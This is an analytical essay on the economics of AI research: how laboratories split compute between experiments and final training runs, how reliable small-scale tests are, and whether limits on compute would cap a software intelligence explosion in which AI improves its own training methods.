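Filtering out bad pages leaves less text to train on. The RefinedWeb filter kept 13% of the sample, so the same amount of training repeated each page almost eight times as often. A large model trained for long enough learned more from varied text of mixed quality than from further repetition of good text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which a looser quality threshold overtook a stricter one after about 5 billion tokens in one setting and 14 billion in a setting with more data. With ten times as much data, the stricter threshold stayed ahead.

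These results show that a good choice for a 15-million-parameter model can be a bad one for a 330-million-parameter model, even though both are tiny by frontier standards. They do not mean that laboratories should stop filtering now, because Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive without filters could become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP, 50,000 times the compute of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run.

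### Predicting test scores

A model's performance on a particular task is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

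Small changes in method also altered the trends. Two studies tested models on ten of the same tasks, and on three the results followed visibly different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found steady improvement and the other found rises and falls. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at the same loss.

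The 39% figure applies to individual tasks under one forecasting method. The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), predicted average performance over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work, so the two results are compatible. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

Unpredictable test scores matter less when a laboratory changes only the model and keeps the data fixed, because designs with the same loss usually get about the same score. But there are exceptions. Chen and Wei trained two pre-norm models with 3 billion parameters on the same data, a wide one with 128 layers and a deep, narrow one with 512. The wide model had the lower training loss, but their average test scores were close, and the deep model did better on mathematics word problems, an advantage that a laboratory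 looking only at loss would have missed.

### Do some ideas still need large tests?

Work by Lourie and colleagues weakens one common argument for large tests. When a comparison between two methods gives different results in a small model and a large one, the cause may be poor tuning at either size. The difference is therefore weak evidence that an idea needs testing at large scale, unless the researchers tuned both methods carefully at both sizes. The work also shows that researchers can get better clues from small models than a single score, such as how hard a method is to tune and whether tuning gets easier as the model grows.

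But their experiments were far smaller than frontier runs. They showed that a law fitted to small models can predict the best loss at 64 times the compute. Their 268-million-parameter models took about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP each, and a frontier run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP uses more than a million times as much. Xiao's crossover, at 2–3 × 10^20 FLOP, is also well above the range they tested.

Their experiments also could not reveal problems with long documents, communication among thousands of chips or reinforcement learning, because they used texts of at most 1,024 tokens, at most eight chips and no reinforcement learning. More thorough tuning would not make these problems appear in a small model.

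Results from models with fewer than 300 million parameters are therefore most useful for large differences with an understood cause, such as a design that becomes harder to train as networks deepen. They are much less useful for deciding whether a 5% gain will survive in a frontier model. The paper narrows the claim that some ideas need testing at large scale but does not refute it. Small experiments can replace many large ones for ordinary changes to architecture and training, especially if researchers confirm the winner at an intermediate size, but not for ideas that depend on an ability or a problem that small models lack.

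A blind test would be stronger evidence than the normalisation case, where the researchers already knew the accepted answer. A frontier laboratory could pick some ideas that worked in its large models and some that failed, then ask a team that does not know the outcomes to predict them from small experiments. If the team rejected few of the ideas that had worked, the laboratory could move compute from large tests to small ones with more confidence.

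## Where does laboratories' compute go, and how should it be divided?

Laboratories spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated how much goes to final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
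| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, while OpenAI's figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To work out what the Chinese companies' final runs cost, Denain and Wu took an estimate of the FLOP behind each released model and applied this formula:

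cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models they assumed that a chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that initial training achieves about 15% to 35% of that speed (the utilisation), and that each chip costs about $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The cost ranges from $1.2 million under the most favourable of these assumptions to $5.6 million under the least favourable. They matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for development months before a release.

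MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute in 2025. Training it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, since the total still includes the experiments that led to Hailuo.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of calculation may differ because chips do less useful work during research, when they wait between runs or repeat failed jobs. If final runs take 10% of spending at 30% utilisation, and everything else runs at 15%, final runs perform 18% of the calculation. Some of the remaining money pays for synthetic data and unreleased models, not for testing ideas.

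### Research, customers and staff

Epoch AI has also compared research compute with other costs at Anthropic and the two Chinese companies. The percentages show each item's share of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
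| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. If MiniMax had balanced the two in the way Greenblatt and Lifland describe, 1% more research compute would add about three times as much progress as 1% more staff. The ratio for researchers alone is higher, since not all staff do research.

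The figures are rough. Epoch AI calls the figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they come from press reports. Its two analyses of MiniMax also give almost the same total spending, although one covers nine months and the other covers the full twelve months that include them.

Anthropic published better figures in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares in the United States. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The press reports for 2025 imply that serving customers took about 40%. The two sources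 may define the categories differently, but there is no sign that serving customers crowded out research, even though revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the previous six months. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the bill at $9.863 billion. About half of it, $5 billion, paid for chips rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these chips cost significantly more than comparable ones under the company's multi-year contracts, so its compute grew less than its spending. Anthropic's willingness to pay the premium suggests that it was short of chips, though it may have needed them for customers rather than research.

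Money seems to be less of a constraint. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt supports one part of Anthropic's expansion, and that lenders agreed to much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

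OpenAI has not published an equivalent filing, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its share sale in 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

Google and Meta have to divide their chips between AI research and other businesses. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, while OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Roughly half of Google's compute went to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shared the rest with systems such as video recommendation. Epoch AI is therefore unsure whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems.

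Elon Musk's company xAI has rented out many of its chips. It had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use an entire data centre holding about 300,000, plus part of another. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a price of $1.25 billion a month from the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic presumably expected to get more out of those chips than xAI did. But xAI was also building more capacity, and SpaceX may have wanted the income.

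### How much should go to experiments?

A laboratory that spends 90% of its research compute on something other than final runs may seem to have its priorities wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends a share s of its compute on experiments and the rest on a single final run, and that the experiments raise its compute multiplier in proportion to s^r. Its effective compute is then proportional to:

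(1 − s) · s^r

This is highest when s = r/(1 + r). If doubling the experiments doubles the multiplier, r is 1 and the laboratory should spend half its compute on experiments. If r is 0.5, it should spend a third. A share of 90% makes sense only if r is 9, which is hard to believe because 10% more experiments would then more than double the multiplier.

The calculation leaves out that a discovery can improve many later models, while a final run produces only one. If k models benefit equally, and the laboratory values each percentage improvement in each model equally, the best share for research is kr/(1 + kr). If r is 1 and a discovery helps nine models, the best share is 90%. Companies have other reasons to limit the size of a final run, such as the cost of serving a larger model to users.

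Ideas whose benefits grow with scale are a reason to spend more compute on both final training runs and experiments. A larger final run gets more out of the ideas of this kind that a laboratory already has, as the transformer's history shows. But finding the next one may take larger experiments, which leaves less compute for the final run.

### Few large tests or many small ones?

OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, and its other research compute cost about $4.5 billion. If spent entirely on tests, the $4.5 billion would have paid for 900 tests at $5 million each or 90 at $50 million each. If the benefits of many valuable ideas appear only in large models, a laboratory should shift towards fewer, larger tests.

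Someone must also decide whose ideas get large tests. If 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips equally, each has 100, and a test that needs 10,000 chips can go ahead only if 100 people pool their shares. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google, described this problem at Google Brain on the Latent Space podcast in 2024. He said researchers there received credits to buy chip time, and anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade about 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thought OpenAI had beaten Google to large language models because it concentrated on a few big bets. He wasn't a neutral judge, having helped to lead OpenAI at the time, but his account explains how a company with more chips could still run smaller tests.

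A drawback of central control is that an idea the people in charge dislike can't get compute from anyone else. Suppose 100 unusual ideas include five good ones, and that anyone judging them would back 20% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. A single committee would fund about six tests and find one good idea. Five research leaders who judged independently, each with their own compute budget, would fund about 25 tests and find three or four good ideas. They would use over four times as much compute to find over three times as many good ideas. That may be worthwhile if the ideas are important enough, but the benefit disappears if the five leaders think alike.

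Laboratories put some ideas into a final run without first proving them on smaller models. Suppose an untested idea has a 30% chance of multiplying effective compute by 3 and a 70% chance of multiplying it by 0.7. Repeated over many models, this gamble would raise effective compute by an average of about 8% per model. If a test using 5% of the compute could first show whether the idea works, the average gain would be 32%. Betting on an untested idea therefore makes sense mainly when any informative test would take too much compute.

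Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with little compute are more willing to try risky new methods, while frontier companies may stick to proven ones because a failed run costs them more. The size of the run can't fully explain this caution, since a successful new method also saves more compute in a larger run. A leading company may also be cautious because it would lose customers and its lead if its new model were bad.

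The case for many small tests is that they cover more ideas. In the earlier screening example, a laboratory with an unlimited supply of ideas found four times as many useful ones by running small tests first. Quick results should also improve researchers' judgement, because someone who sees ten results a week gets more practice at predicting them than someone who waits a month for one.

Small tests can also use chips that a large test cannot. Anthropic rents four kinds of chip from several suppliers and has built software to assign work to them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A large training run usually needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, while a small one can run on whatever chips are available. Cancelling a thousand small tests may therefore not free enough suitable chips for one large test.

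A laboratory can also set compute aside for exploration, so that projects with no immediate use do not have to compete with the next release. This need not take much of the total. Five per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been $250 million, more than MiniMax or Z.ai spent in a year. By the Chinchilla formula, a final run with 5% less compute has a reducible loss only about 0.9% higher. The exploration makes up for the compute it uses if it raises the multiplier of everything else by a little more than 5%.

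Such promises are hard to keep when chips are short. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike that worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The team worked on safety rather than better training methods, but any project that the next product does not depend on can run short of compute in the same way.

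### Companies with less compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a company could make up for a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, copying them, or distilling stronger models by training on their outputs. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

Companies with little compute have invented important methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. But Epoch AI thinks such companies are unlikely to out-invent the leaders overall. They can run fewer tests, and some of the best ideas are more useful to companies with more compute. The transformer is one such idea. On the MIT group's curves, when the compute used to train a transformer rises tenfold, the compute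 an LSTM would need to match it rises about twentyfold. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying lets a follower skip many failed experiments, because once a leading company releases a model, its rivals know that at least one approach works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and very roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

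A follower can save only so much by copying. A released model reveals little about the ideas its developer rejected, so a follower that departs from the known recipe may repeat the same failures. Followers also have to work out the details and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader moves ahead. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their methods. Even a follower that copied perfectly would still need the compute to train an equally large model. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have had $500 million worth, enough for the same final training runs but no experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai had less than half of that.

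Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers most. Developers can pass on R1's reasoning skills with about 4 billion tokens of its output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, in what Anthropic describes as a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

Distillation saves compute but loses some performance, particularly in small models. On AIME, DeepSeek's distilled models scored 72.6% at 32 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do worse outside popular benchmarks. A leading company can keep its strongest model private, and followers will probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

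If followers can skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is not much higher than OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Z.ai's figure also includes only the computing services it bought, not the hardware it owns.

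Even accurate shares for many more companies might not settle the question. Copying reduces the need for experiments, which raises the share of compute that goes to final runs. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for the final run, which lowers that share. A follower that does both could have the same split as a leader while using far less compute for each. It might also use the compute it saves to explore its own ideas, so a low share for final runs would not show that it had failed to learn from others.

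### What universities can do with a few chips

Some influential experiments cost very little. The MIT group used eight chips for three days, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,200 at $2 per chip-hour. By Denain and Wu's formula, Lourie and colleagues' comparison of pre-norm and post-norm cost about $4,500, assuming 25% utilisation. Tiny models use chips less efficiently than that, so the true cost was probably several times higher, but many university groups could still afford it.

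Academics can make important discoveries with only a few chips when the benefit does not depend on the size of the model. FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2022, calculates attention while moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory. It gives the same results as the usual method, so the researchers could check that it was correct and measure the saving without training a frontier model. Its value grew as companies began to work with longer texts.

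Researchers can also study models that someone else has paid to train. Baherwani and colleagues could do this with Pythia because its developers had released copies saved at many points during training. Such work can explain why an idea fails in small models, which helps others judge when a larger test is worthwhile.

Universities still depend on companies to find out whether many of their ideas work at scale. Keller Jordan developed Muon while competing to train a small model as fast as possible, and companies such as Moonshot AI then showed that it also worked in very large ones. A thorough study of reinforcement learning costs far more than most university groups can afford. At $2 an hour, the 400,000 chip-hours in Khatri and colleagues' study would cost $800,000.

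Academics' dependence on companies for large tests affects which of their ideas survive. A company is more likely to pay for a large test of a method that already looks good in small models, as Muon did. An academic whose idea looks worse than the standard method at a billion parameters needs other grounds to persuade a company to test it.

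## How far can more research labour make up for a lack of compute?

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still hire more researchers or run more copies of an AI system that does research. How much this helps depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for such questions, but the main attempt to fit it to AI laboratories gave two opposite answers.

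### A formula for labour and compute

A production function is a formula that relates inputs to output. Most of this debate uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F is the pace of research they produce together. All three are multiples of today's level, so each equals 1 today. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At σ = 0, compute and labour work only in fixed proportions, such as one cluster of chips per researcher. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ), which is √(K · L) when γ = 1/2.

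Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory gets ten times the labour but no more compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, every exponent in the formula is −1:

F = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 = 1.8

Suppose research labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, and a constant-elasticity model gives the two equal weight. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8, times as fast. Extra labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so no amount of it can make progress more than twice as fast as today. With an elasticity of 1, progress becomes √10, or 3.2, times as fast. With an elasticity of 2, it becomes (0.5 + 0.5 · √10)², or 4.3, times as fast.

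| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

Economists call labour and compute complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, adding labour alone can speed up progress only to a limit, which rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. One of Forethought's interviewees expected 900 times the labour to speed up progress 3 to 10 times, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

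The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and use that share as its weight. With this weight, ten times the labour makes progress only 2.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and the maximum speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 2 times to 1.5 times.

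### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. The CES formula then implies:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

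If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests whose size is a fixed fraction of the company's largest training runs. That number is x · K/T, where T is training compute and x reflects how small a useful test can be. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is reliable, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term:

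ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(T) + constant

This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

| Data or method | Compute version | Near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
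| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the compute version is less stable than that suggests. Its elasticity falls below 1 when compute prices are calculated differently, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too uncertain to rule out a value of 1.

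The data are also weak. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not distort the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is little evidence that it is right. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

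Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimated elasticity, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This suggests that the compute version leaves out something important, though the version with training compute may also be wrong.

### Must experiments grow with frontier models?

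The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory's compute per researcher grows 400-fold, and its largest training run grows 1,000-fold.

The laboratory has responded to a tenfold fall in the price of raw compute by using 400 times as much per researcher, so the elasticity for raw compute is ln 400/ln 10 = 2.6. But an experiment that is always 1% of the size of the largest run now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run only 0.4 times as many per researcher. That is a small cut for such a large price rise, so the elasticity for these experiments is −ln 0.4/ln 100 = 0.2.

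The right calculation depends on how large an experiment must be to test the ideas that laboratories have not yet found. If a run of 10^20 FLOP could always show whether an idea is good, testing an idea would not take more compute as frontier models grew, and raw compute would be the right input. If tests must grow with frontier models because the value of some ideas depends on scale, the right input is the number of near-frontier experiments.

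More reliable small experiments would not by themselves settle how far labour can replace compute. If the careful tuning that Lourie and colleagues propose let every laboratory use tests a tenth of the usual size, x would rise tenfold once, and the number of useful experiments would rise with it, but replacing experiments with labour would be no easier. For labour to keep making up for a lack of compute, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the compute in a frontier run.

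### Forethought's case against a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI researchers argued that a shortage of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. They cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing as an example of how strongly inputs can limit each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this elasticity would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace, slightly above the table's figure because of rounding. Elasticity estimates from across the economy imply limits of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

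Forethought thinks most of these ceilings are too low. The economic studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour thousands of times. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise their work to use whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

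The studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than hiring better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its staff were as good as its best employee than if they were all of median quality. Factories have less to gain from exceptional workers, who cannot redesign a washing machine's production line to run on a thousandth of the equipment.

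Another argument is that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that avoids expensive experiments. Suppose that half of today's progress comes from ideas testable in small models, with an elasticity of 2, and half from ideas that need near-frontier tests, with an elasticity of 0.2. Ten times the labour speeds up the first half 4.3 times and the second only 1.2 times, so total progress becomes 2.8 times as fast. With 100 times the labour, it becomes almost 16 times as fast, nearly all from the first half. The argument holds only if the small-model ideas do not run out and can improve frontier models without the ideas that need near-frontier tests.

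Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. It concludes that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages, because values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the results already differ at 1,000 times the labour, which speeds up progress 10 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at only 10% to 40%.

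### Did progress slow when training runs outgrew compute?

Forethought also argues that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can train twice as many such models with the same compute. Better AI would then provide both more labour and more experiments, easing the shortage of compute.

Someone who thinks near-frontier experiments are essential can answer that the final run also uses the better method. If the laboratory uses the compute this saves to train a more capable model, it has to test on more capable models too, and it can run no more tests than before. For this reason, better methods don't change the number of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

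Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, but Forethought sees no sign that progress slowed.

But the world's supply of compute is the wrong comparison if each laboratory kept enough for its own tests. Suppose a laboratory raises its budget for a final run from $1 million to $100 million, and always spends an additional 50% of that budget on tests that each cost 0.1% of the final run. It can afford 500 tests at either budget. As costs rise, fewer laboratories can pay for this many tests, but those at the frontier need not run fewer.

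OpenAI could probably afford more tests at near-frontier scale in 2025 than before, because its research budget rose while GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Comparable figures for the previous decade do not exist.

The claim that progress did not slow is also less certain than it seems, because the MIT experiments showed that measured progress can continue without new ideas as long as training runs keep growing. A drop in the number of near-frontier experiments could therefore have slowed discovery without slowing the usual measure of progress.

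### Results far from today's mix

The CES formula gives strange results when compute is very scarce. According to Greenblatt and Lifland, the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and 2025. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, today's staff with a ten-millionth of today's compute would progress five million times more slowly. Researchers in 2012 had even less compute than that, and their work was nothing like that slow. An elasticity of 2 makes compute matter absurdly little, since researchers with no computers at all would still progress at a quarter of today's pace.

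Equal weights in the formula make sense only when more of either input would speed up research. In a laboratory equipped only with an abacus, another AI researcher would add almost nothing, so compute would carry nearly all the weight. If that laboratory assumed equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it would wrongly conclude that no number of chips could more than double its pace. Today's laboratories pay high salaries and also queue for chips, so neither weight can be close to zero.

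That answer supports the formula near today's mix of inputs, but not across the field's history. The version that counts near-frontier experiments fits that history better, because the number of these experiments has changed much less than raw compute. The past is therefore good evidence against treating raw compute as a strong complement to labour, but much weaker evidence against treating near-frontier experiments that way.

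### A company with slow staff

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question through three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median for a frontier company | A normal mix | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
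| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thought in a calendar year. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by as much in the opposite direction. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieved in a tenth of its year or less. If losing that much speed, staff and skill slows progress at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up about tenfold or more. His best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

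The changes in staff numbers are unequal because large teams duplicate work. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that useful labour falls roughly threefold when staff is cut fivefold, and rises roughly threefold when staff is multiplied by 50. Combined with the difference in speed, this changes labour about 150-fold in each direction, before any allowance for quality.

Under the CES formula with equal weights, if the elasticity of substitution is 1, SlowCorp is 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12 times faster. If the elasticity is 0.5, SlowCorp is about 75 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do badly and still expect compute to limit AutomatedCorp. Expecting AutomatedCorp to speed up by the same factor that SlowCorp slows down means assuming an elasticity of 1.

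Greenblatt and Lifland question why extra research labour should stop helping at the size of today's workforce. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. These aliens could also believe, wrongly, that faster researchers would hardly help them.

One answer is that companies choose their mix of inputs. A farmer buys water until more would add little to the harvest. Losing almost all the water would ruin the crop, while having a hundred times more would hardly improve it. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this explains much, since laboratories have worked with vastly different amounts of compute and cannot buy employees who think 50 times faster. Their reply is good for the speed and quality of researchers, which companies have never been able to adjust freely, but weaker for the number of researchers, which companies can adjust by hiring.

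A reader commenting on the essay objected that laboratories have adapted their methods to today's ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and no time for a normal training run. If AI research had always worked under those conditions, researchers would have automated far more of their experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. SlowCorp would then lose less than Greenblatt supposes and, by symmetry, AutomatedCorp would gain less.

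AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final training run, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, so that more of its experiments were close to full size. The final run would then use about 1,000 times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in methods, which very fast researchers might make up. But some discoveries depend on abilities that smaller models lack. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 suggests that 10^25 FLOP is enough for known methods of reasoning, but the next important idea may still need a larger model.

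### When better AI supplies the labour

If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds research labour. Whitfill and Wu model the rate at which methods improve as θ · A^φ · F^λ, where A is the quality of current methods, θ is a constant, and φ sets whether improvements become easier or harder to find as methods get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work.

They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of AI researchers grows with A, while the chips stay fixed. Progress then keeps accelerating under these conditions:

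| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and compute has a weight of two-thirds. If the elasticity is above 1, the sum is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the sum is 0.77 and progress slows down. If it is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1, but then a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

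Ho and Whitfill reach a similar result by estimating how much methods improve when research inputs double. Their central estimates from counts of published papers were above 1, meaning that each doubling of inputs more than doubled efficiency, though the uncertainty was large. But at an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, labour has a weight of only about a third, and extra AI researchers add only to labour. Dividing all the estimates by three puts them below the level needed for an explosion.

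Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider the existing evidence on how easily labour can replace compute inconclusive, so they ask how much a better AI system must add to research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI capability > 1

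They set the first at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Research effort must therefore rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point on the index. Employees at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over a 16-point rise in the index, that is only about 9% per point.

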